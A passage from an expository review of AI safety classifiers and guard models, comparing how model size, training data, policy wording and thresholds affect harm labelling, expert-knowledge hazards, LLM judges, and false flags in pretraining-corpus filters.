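These two experiments fine-tuned every model size on the same data, which gives small models their best chance of performing well. Pinzuti, Tüscher and Ferreira Castro (2025), in *Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification*, instead compared Llama models of 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, mostly without fine-tuning. They had GPT-3.5 turn each of 15,869 posts from public mental-health datasets into three texts, one safe, one borderline and one unsafe. The models then sorted the texts into those three groups, either from instructions alone or with a few labelled examples in the prompt.

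| Parameters | Accuracy, instructions only | Accuracy, with examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 49.5% | 80.3% |
| 3 billion | 50.9% | 78.0% |
| 8 billion | 48.7% | 80.6% |
| 70 billion | 66.1% | 87.4% |

Between 1 and 8 billion parameters, size made no consistent difference. The 70-billion model was clearly better in both columns, but giving the 1-billion model a handful of examples improved its results more than switching to the 70-billion model without examples.

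The gap between model sizes was wider on a harder task, naming the type of harm in an unsafe text. With examples in the prompt, accuracy averaged over three types of harm was 33% for the 1-billion-parameter model, 65% for 3 billion, 76% for 8 billion and 84% for 70 billion. The smallest model got every text about suicide and self-harm right and every text about drugs or violence wrong, as it would if it gave the same answer every time.

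Fine-tuning closed this gap. The fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model averaged 86%, slightly ahead of the 70-billion-parameter model with examples. DistilBERT, a small encoder that da Cruz Filho and colleagues also used as a student, averaged about 84% after fine-tuning.

The result is less impressive because GPT-3.5 wrote all the test texts to a fixed recipe. It was told to include a concrete harmful element in every unsafe text and to leave such elements out of every borderline text. A fine-tuned model can learn these patterns from thousands of examples, while a prompted model sees only a few. Pinzuti and colleagues acknowledge that such stylistic traces may have inflated the scores. They also fine-tuned only the 1-billion-parameter Llama, so it is unknown how far ahead a fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model would have been.

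### When the smaller guard model scores higher

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a well-known counterexample to these gains. It tested 19 guard models and moderation services on more than 100,000 items from eight domains, including social media, finance, law and computer code. The items were derived from over 150 real policy documents, and each harmful item was paired with a harmless one on the same subject. Llama Guard 3 averaged a higher F1 with 1 billion parameters (0.485) than with 8 billion (0.423), and IBM's Granite Guardian did better with 3 billion (0.774) than with 5 billion (0.749). The paper concludes that scale alone does not guarantee better moderation.

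The Llama Guard comparison only weakly supports that conclusion. Across the paper's twelve groups of test items, the 1-billion-parameter model flagged between 44% and 53% of the harmful items. On one social-media platform, it flagged harmless items at nearly the same rate, about 46%, so its labels there were little better than chance. The 8-billion-parameter model flagged about 9% of those harmless items.

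Half of the items in this test are harmful, so flagging at random gives 50% recall, 50% precision and an F1 of 0.5. Flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.667, which is higher than the score of either version of Llama Guard. The 8-billion-parameter model scored lower because it flagged little outside the kinds of content it usually handles. In the computer-code domain it caught only 7.5% of the harmful items, and recall that low keeps F1 low even if the model flags few harmless items.

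The Granite Guardian result also looks like a matter of thresholds, since the smaller model flagged more of both harmful and harmless content. The 3-billion model had higher recall than the 5-billion model in all twelve groups, but on the same social-media platform it falsely flagged 37% of harmless items, compared with 18% for the larger one. Kang and colleagues recorded only each model's yes-or-no verdict, because several commercial services give no score, so the two models can't be compared at an equal false-flag rate. The log-space measure from Anthropic's experiment avoids this problem by covering a range of thresholds.

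*POLY-GUARD* left a third pair, Google's ShieldGemma, out of its size comparison because both versions performed poorly. However, the 9-billion-parameter version had a higher F1 than the 2-billion-parameter version in all twelve groups. On social-media messages, the scores were 0.387 and 0.048 respectively. With that pair included, the paper's evidence is mixed and no longer favours small models.

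A mismatch of policies explains much of what remains. Llama Guard judges text against a list of hazard categories, and the team left every guard model on its default settings. The 8-billion-parameter model did much better than the 1-billion-parameter model on social media (F1 of 0.61 to 0.64, against about 0.47) and cybersecurity (0.82 against 0.52). It did worse than the smaller model on workplace conduct, education and computer code. Many of the rules in those domains concern problems such as undisclosed conflicts of interest or biased hiring software, which a list of hazards for a chatbot may not cover. A capable labeler that follows the wrong policy will consistently pass such items, so it will catch fewer of them than a labeler that answers at random, which will catch half.

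Li and colleagues measured the effect of the policy text more directly by running the same large models on the same reasoning traces with two sets of instructions, the standard ones from Llama Guard 3 and their own. On traces from open models, the new instructions raised GPT-4o's F1 from 0.760 to 0.878 but lowered the F1 of Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter model from Google, from 0.816 to 0.737. Both changes are several times larger than the 0.028 difference between the 3-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter models in their size comparison. A ranking of labelers of different sizes can therefore depend on how the instructions are worded.

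### Training that outweighs size

Thresholds and policies cannot explain every case in which size failed to help. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) held the training data fixed, as the Anthropic team did, and found that model size had almost no effect. They trained three sizes of an existing guard model, Qwen3Guard, on the same 1,000 safety cases, each presented in several formats, such as a single prompt, a conversation and a log of an AI agent's actions. Of the three tests, one used agent logs in an unfamiliar layout, and two supplied a policy that the model had not seen before.

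| Model | F1, agent logs (ATBench) | F1, web-agent policies (PolicyGuardBench) | F1, user-written policies (DynaBench) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UniGuard, 0.6 billion | 0.664 | 0.648 | 0.749 |
| UniGuard, 4 billion | 0.671 | 0.658 | 0.747 |
| UniGuard, 8 billion | 0.668 | 0.658 | 0.750 |

Increasing the model's size from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters changed no score by more than about 0.01. Training changed the scores far more. Before training, the 0.6-billion model had an F1 of 0.098 on the agent logs and 0.043 on the web-agent policies. When the team left the single-agent logs out of the training set, the small model's score fell by about 0.04 on each of those two tests, at least four times the gain from using the 8-billion model on either test.

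Pham and colleagues conclude that the structure of the training examples matters more than model size for handling new formats. That seems right for these tests, but they report F1 at a single threshold, so their results could miss an advantage at very low false-flag rates, where Anthropic found that larger models did better. All three models also learned from the same small set of synthetic cases, and errors in those cases would limit a large model as much as a small one.

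Pretraining and design can have a similar effect. In the medical-token comparison by Rathi and Radford, the 65-million-parameter encoder's lead over ModernBERT-large held on a separate test made up only of educational web pages:

| Labeler | Parameters | F1, validation set | F1, web pages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModernBERT-large | 395 million | 0.794 | 0.812 |
| Encoder trained on educational pages | 65 million | 0.808 | 0.834 |
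| Forward-and-backward pair | 2 × 61 million | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| Same pair, half medical pretraining text | 2 × 61 million | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| Enlarged pair | 113 million | 0.844 | 0.885 |
| Further enlarged pair | 224 million | 0.856 | 0.894 |

On web pages, replacing ModernBERT-large with the smallest pair gained 0.068. Enlarging the pair twice then gained another 0.017 in total, about a quarter as much.

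This comparison was somewhat unfair to ModernBERT-large. A linear probe on a frozen model tests how well the model's existing representation suits the task. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT-large for their biology filter, and fine-tuning might have closed the gap here. The small encoders were also pretrained on the same kind of web page that Rathi and Radford wanted to label. A developer who knows what the corpus looks like can gain the same advantage with few resources.

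Training probably also explains why OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models beat the larger gpt-5-thinking, because OpenAI had taught them specifically to read and apply a policy. The test used OpenAI's own policies, so it may favour models trained to follow policies written in OpenAI's style.

### Familiar test sets

Small specialised labelers may also look good because researchers test them on material that resembles their training data. The results in *Reasoning Shield* allow a rough check, because the team trained on traces from four open models and tested on traces from those four and from four commercial models not in the training set.

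| Labeler | F1, traces from open models | F1, traces from commercial models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReasoningShield, 1 billion, fine-tuned | 0.894 | 0.777 |
| ReasoningShield, 3 billion, fine-tuned | 0.918 | 0.814 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion, prompted | 0.890 | 0.825 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.878 | 0.802 |
| Mistral Small 3.1, 24 billion, prompted | 0.828 | 0.715 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion, prompted | 0.737 | 0.513 |

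The fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model scores 0.028 higher than the prompted 72-billion-parameter model on familiar traces, but 0.011 lower on the unfamiliar commercial traces. This fits only loosely with the idea that larger models handle new material better, because the commercial traces were harder for every labeler in the table, including those not fine-tuned on either kind. Gemma 3 has nine times as many parameters as the fine-tuned model, yet its score dropped more than twice as much.

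*UNIGUARD* reports a much steeper drop. Before the new training, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 0.85 on a standard set of user prompts and about 0.10 on agent logs. The 4-billion version scored 0.08 on the logs, so within this size range, a larger guard model was no better at judging a format it had never learned to judge.

General models not trained specifically for the task did far better on the same logs. GPT-5.2 scored 0.67 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.62. Their broad training probably helped as much as their size, which neither company has published. On the web-agent policies, GPT-5.2 scored 0.82, well above every version of UniGuard, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.63, slightly below the smallest UniGuard. PolicyGuard-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that its developers trained for this task, had the best score on that test, 0.88, but scored 0.07 on the agent logs.

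## Why hazards that need expert knowledge are missed

Guard models trained on general conversations can miss hazards described in specialist terms. *EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the finance term "haircut", which means a cut in the stated value of an asset to allow for risk. Someone who asks how to hide large haircuts in asset valuations may want help misleading investors, but a labeler that has learned only the hairdressing sense of the word is unlikely to flag the request.

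A labeler scores a text by how closely it resembles the harmful and harmless examples in its training set. Violent or abusive words and open statements of bad intent raise the score. If the harm lies in what a technical term implies, and the labeler never learned that implication, the term does not affect the score and the label depends on the other words. Professional language is usually calm, so those words tend to make the text look harmless. The haircut request only partly fits this pattern, because a verb like "hide" is itself a small warning sign.

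One of Choi and colleagues' results fits this account well. Some guard models, including Llama Guard 3, flagged more harmful prompts about finance, medicine and law after the team disguised them with standard techniques, even though a disguise does not make the harm any clearer. The team's explanation is that these models missed the meaning of the original prompts and reacted to the odd form of the disguised ones.

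### A test built around specialist terms

Choi and colleagues built the test from page titles in Wikipedia's finance, healthcare and law categories. GPT-4o picked out terms that someone could misuse, and the team kept 2,646 that at least two of three human reviewers approved. GPT-4o then wrote harmful prompts around each term, with the summary of its Wikipedia article for reference, and harmless prompts from related articles. The team told it to avoid openly harmful keywords in the short harmful prompts. This makes the test hard by design for a labeler that depends on such words, and ordinary traffic is probably easier.

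The test has 2,275 prompts (964 on finance, 771 on medicine and 540 on law), 1,188 of them with a response. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max each wrote out their reasoning and assigned every item to one of 13 harm categories or to "unharmful". The team kept an item only if at least two of the three models chose the same category. One published example is an answer about profiting from short delays in currency prices. Qwen labelled it as fraud. Claude recognised the method as a legitimate and widely used form of trading, and Gemini also labelled the answer unharmful.

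Experts checked only the finance items, about 42% of the test, although the paper describes the test as annotated by experts. Three bank employees, who are also co-authors, reviewed each finance item, and a label stood if two of them agreed on it. Their labels closely matched the models' labels, with a Cohen's kappa between the two sets of 0.89 on prompts and 0.98 on responses. Some of that agreement may be because the reviewers saw the models' label beside each item before choosing their own.

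The medical labels have the weakest support. Across the whole dataset, all three models chose the same category for 76% of the finance prompts but only 50% of the healthcare prompts, and no medical expert checked the result. (Two models can disagree about the category and still agree that a prompt is harmful, so these figures exaggerate the doubt.)

The table gives each guard model's F1 on prompts, then on responses. Four of the models label only responses.

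| Guard model | Parameters | Finance | Medicine | Law | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard | 7 billion | 0.663 / 0.588 | 0.412 / 0.237 | 0.659 / 0.448 | 0.593 / 0.465 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8 billion | 0.787 / 0.817 | 0.722 / 0.712 | 0.742 / 0.680 | 0.755 / 0.753 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 0.743 / 0.876 | 0.691 / 0.819 | 0.675 / 0.804 | 0.711 / 0.842 |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 7 billion | 0.848 / 0.918 | 0.777 / 0.780 | 0.857 / 0.881 | 0.829 / 0.872 |
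| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 7 billion | 0.731 / 0.812 | 0.623 / 0.578 | 0.755 / 0.762 | 0.705 / 0.739 |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | 0.024 / 0.013 | 0.385 / 0.207 | 0.118 / 0.098 | 0.173 / 0.093 |
| HarmBench-Llama | 13 billion | – / 0.662 | – / 0.596 | – / 0.677 | – / 0.645 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | 7 billion | – / 0.707 | – / 0.630 | – / 0.705 | – / 0.685 |
| MD-Judge | 7 billion | – / 0.842 | – / 0.709 | – / 0.876 | – / 0.814 |
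| BeaverDam | 7 billion | – / 0.769 | – / 0.592 | – / 0.691 | – / 0.703 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 0.848 / 0.824 | 0.810 / 0.628 | 0.880 / 0.831 | 0.844 / 0.774 |
| ExpGuard | 7 billion | 0.941 / 0.967 | 0.912 / 0.862 | 0.946 / 0.924 | 0.933 / 0.927 |

Most of the models did worst on medicine. ExpGuard has the best overall score on both prompts and responses, and the team trained it partly on specialist prompts made in the same way as the test.

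Some low scores in the table have causes other than a lack of knowledge. ShieldGemma flagged only about 10% of the harmful prompts at its default threshold, but it would have caught 55% at a threshold that falsely flags 5% of harmless ones. Three of the four moderation services the team tested (Detoxify, Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service) had an overall F1 below 0.01. They mainly detect content such as insults, threats, hate and violence, so accounting fraud falls outside their policies.

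### Whether ExpGuard's gain came from size

The paper highlights ExpGuard's lead over WildGuard, an open guard model from 2024, which it gives as "up to" 8.9 percentage points on prompts and 15.3 on responses. These are the gaps in the overall scores, and the gaps in medicine are larger, at 10.2 and 23.4 points. WildGuard was the strongest rival on prompts, but on responses Aegis-Guard Defensive did much better than WildGuard and trailed ExpGuard by 5.5 points.

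Size can't explain the gap between ExpGuard and WildGuard, because both have 7 billion parameters. They start from different base models, so Choi and colleagues also trained a version of ExpGuard on WildGuard's base. It scored 0.956 on prompts and 0.891 on responses, still far ahead of WildGuard. Even a version with 1.5 billion parameters beat WildGuard, scoring 0.896 on prompts and 0.927 on responses. Increasing the size from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters added 0.057 on prompts but only 0.010 on responses, which is no more than the variation between repeated training runs.

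The team then retrained the 7-billion-parameter model without the specialist examples. Its F1 on prompts fell from 0.933 to 0.853, almost level with WildGuard's 0.844, so nearly all of its lead on prompts came from the specialist data. Its F1 on responses barely changed, from 0.927 to 0.920, so its lead over WildGuard there must come from something else.

Much of it looks like a difference in thresholds. At their default settings, WildGuard misses 37.1% of harmful responses and falsely flags 1.1% of harmless ones, while ExpGuard misses 10.5% and falsely flags 6.8%. Choi and colleagues also report recall at equal false-flag rates, averaged over the three domains:

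| | WildGuard | ExpGuard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts, 1% false flags | 67.0% | 86.2% |
| Prompts, 5% false flags | 78.2% | 91.3% |
| Responses, 1% false flags | 64.2% | 64.2% |
| Responses, 5% false flags | 82.0% | 86.6% |

At a 1% false-flag rate, the lead on responses disappears, and WildGuard is slightly ahead in medicine and law. The lead on prompts remains large. The difference is probably because a response makes explicit what a short prompt leaves implicit, so a labeler needs less knowledge of the term. Many of the harmless responses are also plain refusals, which are easy to recognise.

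The prompt result is good evidence that specialist training examples help, but what the model learned from them is less clear. GPT-4o wrote the harmful specialist prompts for both training and testing, so ExpGuard may have learned GPT-4o's writing style as well as the implications of the terms. Prompts written by working bankers or doctors would help separate the two. Much of the test also needed no specialist training, since four earlier guard models all labelled 61% of the prompts correctly.

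Another experiment gives more direct evidence that knowledge matters. Choi and colleagues replaced the 7-billion-parameter model that wrote ExpGuard's training responses with a newer 24-billion-parameter model. ExpGuard's F1 on medical responses rose from 0.862 to 0.907, while its score on finance hardly changed. They think the larger model wrote more accurate harmful answers in specialist fields. If so, a small labeler can improve without getting bigger if a more knowledgeable model writes its training examples. However, the change lowered the average F1 on public tests of general harm from 0.785 to 0.743.

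### What experts work out before they give a score

ExpGuard asks for a yes or no. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, ask how much harm an answer to a scientific question could do. Their benchmark has 2,400 hazardous questions from 12 disciplines, and for 173 of these they had experts score a model's answer. Three PhD candidates from the matching field scored each one independently on two scales from 1 to 4:

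- *Executability* is how close the answer comes to a complete procedure that would work. An answer scores 1 if nearly all the critical steps are missing.
- *Net-new risk* is how much the answer adds to what anyone could easily find. Common knowledge scores 1, and information that is extremely hard to get from open sources scores 4.

Before scoring, the experts checked the answer against papers, patents and web sources, separated real science from invented science, and identified what would stop the procedure from working. Annotation took an average of 1.47 hours, and each of the two rounds of review added 0.62 hours. At 1.47 hours each, the 198,184 examples used for the biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* would have taken about 290,000 hours, or about 145 working years, to label, which is impractical for any developer.

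To compare models with the experts, Li and colleagues used *quadratic weighted kappa*, a measure of agreement for scores that have an order. Let O(i, j) be the share of items to which one labeler gives score i and the other gives j. Let E(i, j) be the share expected by chance, if each labeler used every score as often as it really did but without regard to the item. Then

kappa = 1 − [Σ (i − j)² O(i, j)] / [Σ (i − j)² E(i, j)].

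Because the difference is squared, a disagreement of three levels counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one level. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two labelers each use the four levels equally often, differ by one level on half of the items, and agree on the rest. Their average squared difference is 0.5, compared with 2.5 expected by chance, so kappa is 1 − 0.5/2.5 = 0.8.

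Three models scored the same answers, both directly from a single set of instructions and with help. To score executability with help, each model used web searches and specialist databases to write a ten-item checklist of what a complete answer would need, then checked the answer against each item. To score net-new risk with help, it picked out up to ten technical claims from the answer and searched for each one to see how easily a person could find it.

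| Model | Executability, direct | Executability, with help | Net-new risk, direct | Net-new risk, with help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.296 | 0.541 | 0.410 | 0.551 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.486 | 0.742 | 0.305 | 0.742 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.548 | 0.764 | 0.397 | 0.722 |

OpenAI and Google have not published the sizes of their models, but GPT-4o-mini is an older budget model and Gemini 3.1 Pro was near the frontier when the study began. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts much more than GPT-4o-mini did on executability, but about equally on net-new risk. A plausible explanation is that net-new risk depends on what is already public, which a model can't reliably work out from memory however well it reasons.

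With help, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, did far better than Gemini 3.1 Pro did without it. For this task, access to knowledge therefore helped more than using a stronger model. But GPT-4o-mini with the same help only matched Gemini without help on executability, so a labeler also has to be able to use what it looks up.

Besides supplying knowledge, Li and colleagues' method broke the job into small steps, gave the model several passes over the text and tied the final score to fixed rules. They compared it with two older methods that split harm into parts but look nothing up. With Gemini doing the scoring, the older methods' agreement with the experts' combined score was 0.283 and 0.407, compared with 0.774 for the new method. This suggests that the lookups matter, but the combined score uses the new method's own formula, which gives that method an advantage.

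Kappa can also mislead when most items have similar scores. Qwen's average error was 0.333 of a level when it scored executability directly. Gemini with help had a much higher kappa, but its average error was slightly larger, at 0.345.

Li and colleagues also tested whether scores depend on the science in an answer. They altered critical values in harmful answers so that the procedures would no longer work, which should lower the scores. Gemini's direct ratings of overall harm hardly changed, but scores from the checklist method fell by 27%. When they instead added safety warnings and left the harmful content unchanged, scores from one of the older methods fell by 54%. So a capable model can also rate an answer by its tone when it has nothing to check the content against, and a small labeler is unlikely to do better.

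### Grading answers to questions the grader cannot answer

Studies unrelated to harm show the same dependence on knowledge more clearly, because their questions have right answers. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested *judges*, which are models that grade other models' answers. Financial professionals wrote 160 difficult questions with answers, then graded 1,200 model responses to these and to some questions from an older test. Judges without a reference answer agreed closely with the experts only on questions the judges could answer correctly themselves. Giving the judges an answer written by an expert largely solved the problem.

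*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) turns this into a simple model. It assumes that a judge without a reference has to solve the question again and compare results. Suppose the judge solves a fraction c of the questions, there are k possible answers, and its mistakes spread evenly over the wrong ones. It then accepts

- a correct answer with probability c, and
- a wrong answer with probability (1 − c) / (k − 1).

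With four options and c = 0.7, the judge accepts 70% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. At c = 0.25, the judge is guessing and accepts 25% of both, so its verdicts carry no information. The paper allows for exceptions where checking an answer is easier than solving the problem, such as when the units are wrong or the judge has a rubric.

For open-ended questions, k is very large and two wrong answers would almost never match, so a judge that knew nothing would reject nearly every answer. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, found close to the opposite in small judges. They computed the answers to 755 questions about perovskite solar cells from 45,441 device records, so the answer key did not depend on anyone's opinion. Three judges marked 4,530 answers as right or wrong. The table shows each judge's agreement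 with the key, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Judge | With the correct answer | With retrieved passages | Question and answer only | Wrong answers accepted, question and answer only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.982 | 0.576 | 0.557 | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.673 | 0.226 | 0.087 | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.621 | 0.248 | 0.112 | 58.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 behaved roughly as the solving model predicts. When it lacked the answer, it rejected about 31% of correct answers and accepted few wrong ones. The small judges accepted about half of the wrong answers, apparently because those answers sounded plausible. One of the six systems tested answered from memory alone and was right only 4.2% of the time. Both small judges ranked it best, and Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3% of its wrong answers. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Chalamalasetti and Vajjala,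 2026) also found that judges give wrong answers too much credit, in experiments covering three languages.

A harm labeler that takes a calm technical text at face value makes a similar mistake. The parallel is loose, because a text can be harmful without being right or wrong as a whole. But the harm a procedure does depends partly on whether it would work, which is close to a question of correctness.

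Knowledge also mattered more than model size in this study. Qwen3-8B with the correct answer agreed with the key slightly better than Claude Opus 5.5 did without it. Retrieved passages barely helped Claude, though retrieval seemed to help a lot in *SciHazard*. The difference is probably due to the questions. Many of the solar-cell answers are medians or counts across large numbers of papers, which eight passages can't confirm. The claims in *SciHazard* are more often single facts that a search can find.

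Even a model that can answer a question may give a wrong verdict on it. In *S2J* (2025), a judge of 7 billion parameters misjudged an average of 34.9% of the problems that it could solve itself, and one of 32 billion misjudged 24.3%. The paper's remedy is to make the judge write out its own solution before it gives a verdict.

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that judges relying on reference answers mark down correct answers that the references omit. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines failures that occur when a judge's own knowledge conflicts with the reference it is given. A safety labeler's reference is its written policy, and gaps in that policy likewise cause it to miss hazards.

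### Where the experts themselves disagree

The experts in *SciHazard* also gave each answer an overall harm score from 1 to 5, but their agreement on it was only moderate. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for more than two people, was 0.568, compared with 0.811 for executability and 0.768 for net-new risk. Li and colleagues attribute this to experts weighting factors differently. One expert may worry more about a detailed procedure with mild consequences, and another about a vague description of something terrible.

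Disagreement among experts limits how closely any labeler can match their scores. On the overall score, pairs of experts agreed with an average weighted kappa of 0.571. If we assume that each expert's score is a true value plus independent error, and treat kappa as a correlation (roughly right with quadratic weights), a perfect labeler would agree with a single expert at only about √0.571, or 0.76. It could reach about 0.89 against the average of three experts. A labeler that exceeded 0.76 with one expert might only be copying that expert's habits.

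Li and colleagues suggest scoring the parts separately and combining them by formula. The combined score has a higher alpha, 0.832, but part of the increase is automatic, because the formula multiplies all three experts' scores by the same severity level for each question, which makes their results more similar.

People and models agree much better when the question is narrower. To set those severity levels, three frontier models looked up how strictly regulators control the substance or technique in a request, and sorted the request into one of four kinds of intent. The models' majority label exactly matched the experts' label on 91% of a sample of 360 questions, with a weighted kappa of 0.96. The bankers who checked ExpGuard's test also had a narrow rule, to mark a prompt unsafe only if it clearly asked for help with breaking or getting around the law.

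Rules like these make labels more consistent, partly by deciding difficult cases in advance, and consistent labels are easier for a small student model to learn. Under the bankers' rule, a request that is legal but ruinous for a client counts as safe, however expert the labeler is.

### From prompts and responses to a training corpus

All of these studies tested prompts, responses or answers to questions, so they are only indirect evidence about corpus filtering. A corpus is easier to label in some ways. The biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* detects a kind of knowledge and does not need to infer a reader's intent. Scientific papers also use technical terms openly and often explain them, so even a keyword list, which gives a simple labeler some expert vocabulary, can catch most harmful papers, as O'Brien and colleagues found.

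A corpus is harder to filter in other ways. ModernBERT-large has about a quarter as many parameters as the smallest version of ExpGuard, and it can't look anything up. The net-new risk method in *SciHazard* makes up to three searches for each of up to ten claims. Running it on the whole *Deep Ignorance* corpus could take more than 12 billion searches. A developer could run it on a sample and train a small filter on the resulting labels, but none of these studies tried that. The filter might learn which topics tend to be dangerous without learning to distinguish a workable procedure from a broken one.

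Part of the net-new risk that the experts measured comes from combining facts from scattered sources, each of which may be harmless by itself. Any filter that scores documents one at a time will also miss this risk, because it could label every source correctly and still leave all the facts in the corpus.

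## Why harmless text is flagged

*SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a study of when to call on a larger labeler, gives an example in which a player of the video game *Hitman* asks for the quickest way to dispose of a body, and the answer suggests dragging it to a closet or a dumpster. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 labels the exchange harmful, while the 8-billion-parameter version correctly labels it safe. Nearly all of the words would fit a real murder, and only the game's title and a mention of its computer-controlled characters show that nobody is in danger.

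One hand-picked example can't show how often this happens, but the error is typical of weak labelers. They respond to a text's subject and vocabulary, which can be the same in harmful and harmless texts.

### How shared words raise a score

The arithmetic is easiest to follow for a bag-of-words classifier that treats every word as separate evidence. A word found in 20% of the harmful training texts and 2% of the harmless ones multiplies the odds that a text is harmful by ten, the ratio of the two shares. If one text in 1,000 is harmful, the odds start at 1 to 999, and three such words raise them to about even, whatever the text says about the things those words name.

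The value of b depends on which harmless texts the developer collected. If few of them are about the sensitive subject, b is too small and the word gets too much weight. An encoder or a guard model can use context to correct for this, but only if its training examples include harmless texts on the same subject.

### Keyword lists for biology

O'Brien and colleagues chose the terms for their biology keyword list in a way that limited its precision. They had Llama 3.3 70B extract technical terms from 15,231 papers that contained the proxy knowledge, then confirm that each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. They kept a term if at least 40% of its occurrences were in those papers, so up to 60% could be in harmless papers. The resulting list of 6,178 terms includes ordinary laboratory vocabulary. On the WMDP papers, the list had 98% recall and 58% precision, so it must have flagged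 about 53% of the harmless texts in that test.

The list's precision fell to 44% once the team added web documents, and on the web documents alone it was only about 13%, with 1,027 harmful documents and 6,637 harmless ones. The list had already flagged all of these web documents, so every harmless one counted as a false flag, and the test can't measure how many harmful web pages the list misses. The true precision may be lower still, because Llama was instructed to label borderline documents harmful and did so.

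To reduce the false flags, the team fine-tuned ModernBERT to recheck whatever the list flagged. They tested the list with and without ModernBERT on the 89 million documents used for *annealing*, a final phase of training with extra science and instructions. The list alone removed 9.36% of these documents, or about 8.3 million. With ModernBERT, the filter removed 4.96%, or about 4.4 million. The small model, which uses the context of each term, therefore kept about 3.9 million documents that the list would have removed, but nobody labelled them to see how many were harmless.

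The second stage also wrongly removed many harmless documents, including a news report on oil prices that mentioned a new COVID variant and an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament cancelled because of the pandemic. Both contain almost no biology. Most of the documents removed from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, also looked harmless. One asked how to protect software from reverse engineering, which has no obvious connection with disease, so a shared subject doesn't explain every false flag. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure precision on the real training data because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. From the samples they read, they concluded that their filters probably have high false-flag rates.

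Longer keyword lists flag more harmless text. In *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, Meng and Zhang (2025) applied three lists to CORD-19, a public collection of research articles on coronaviruses. The narrow list was short and aimed at high precision, the middle list contained hand-picked biosafety terms, and the broad list combined everything. They also used the lists to screen 60 prompts, half of them harmful.

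| Keyword list | Share of CORD-19 removed | Harmful prompts flagged (of 30) | Harmless prompts flagged (of 30) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow | 0.46% | 13 | 1 |
| Middle | 20.87% | 18 | 2 |
| Broad | 70.40% | 22 | 13 |

The broad list caught four more harmful prompts than the middle list but also blocked eleven more harmless ones. The study did not label the articles, so the removal rates are not false-flag rates. But it is unlikely that seven in ten published articles on coronaviruses are dangerous, so a filter that removes that many is mostly detecting the subject.

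Length also matters, because a long document gives a labeler more chances to make a mistake. If a filter scores a document in n chunks, flags it when any chunk crosses the threshold, and has a false-flag rate of f per chunk, then it will wrongly flag a harmless document with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, a harmless document of 20 chunks has about an 18% chance of containing at least one flagged chunk. This calculation assumes that errors are independent across chunks. Chunks of one document usually share a subject, so errors cluster and the true figure would be lower.

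### Text about a harm and text that promotes it

A clinic's guide to recovering from an eating disorder uses much the same vocabulary as a forum that encourages eating disorders. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala et al., 2025), a Microsoft study, therefore sorts web pages into three groups instead of two. "Toxic" pages promote a harm or help someone commit it. "Topical" pages discuss a harm without promoting it, such as news, history, research and medical advice. All other pages are labelled safe. The scheme covers hate and violence, misinformation and bias, sexual content, illegal activity, and self-harm.

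The team had GPT-4o label a million pages from each of three web collections. The last column below, calculated from the other two, gives the approximate precision of a hypothetical labeler that always recognises the subject but never the intent.

| Collection | Promotes a harm | Only about a harm | Precision from subject alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% | 55% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 24% |
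| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% | 27% |

C4 and FineWeb are filtered versions of Common Crawl, a raw collection of web pages. The filtering removed many shopping and pornography sites and kept more news and health pages. Recognising a page's subject is therefore less useful for identifying harmful text in the filtered collections, which developers tend to train on.

To test labelers, Mendu and colleagues had two experts label 491 long pages. The experts agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77. The scores below measure how well each labeler identified the toxic pages. Perspective API is an older tool, trained on online comments, that estimates how likely a reader is to find a text rude or abusive. The other labelers are general models, all given the same instructions.

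| Labeler | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Perspective API | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek R1, 32-billion version | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Perspective's main error here was missing harmful text, probably because it learned mostly from hateful and sexual comments, and two of the five categories fall well outside those topics. The gap between GPT-4o and the other general models is weak evidence of a difference in capability, because the team had refined the instructions using GPT-4o. Every labeler would also have much lower precision on a real collection, where only 2% to 4% of pages are toxic.

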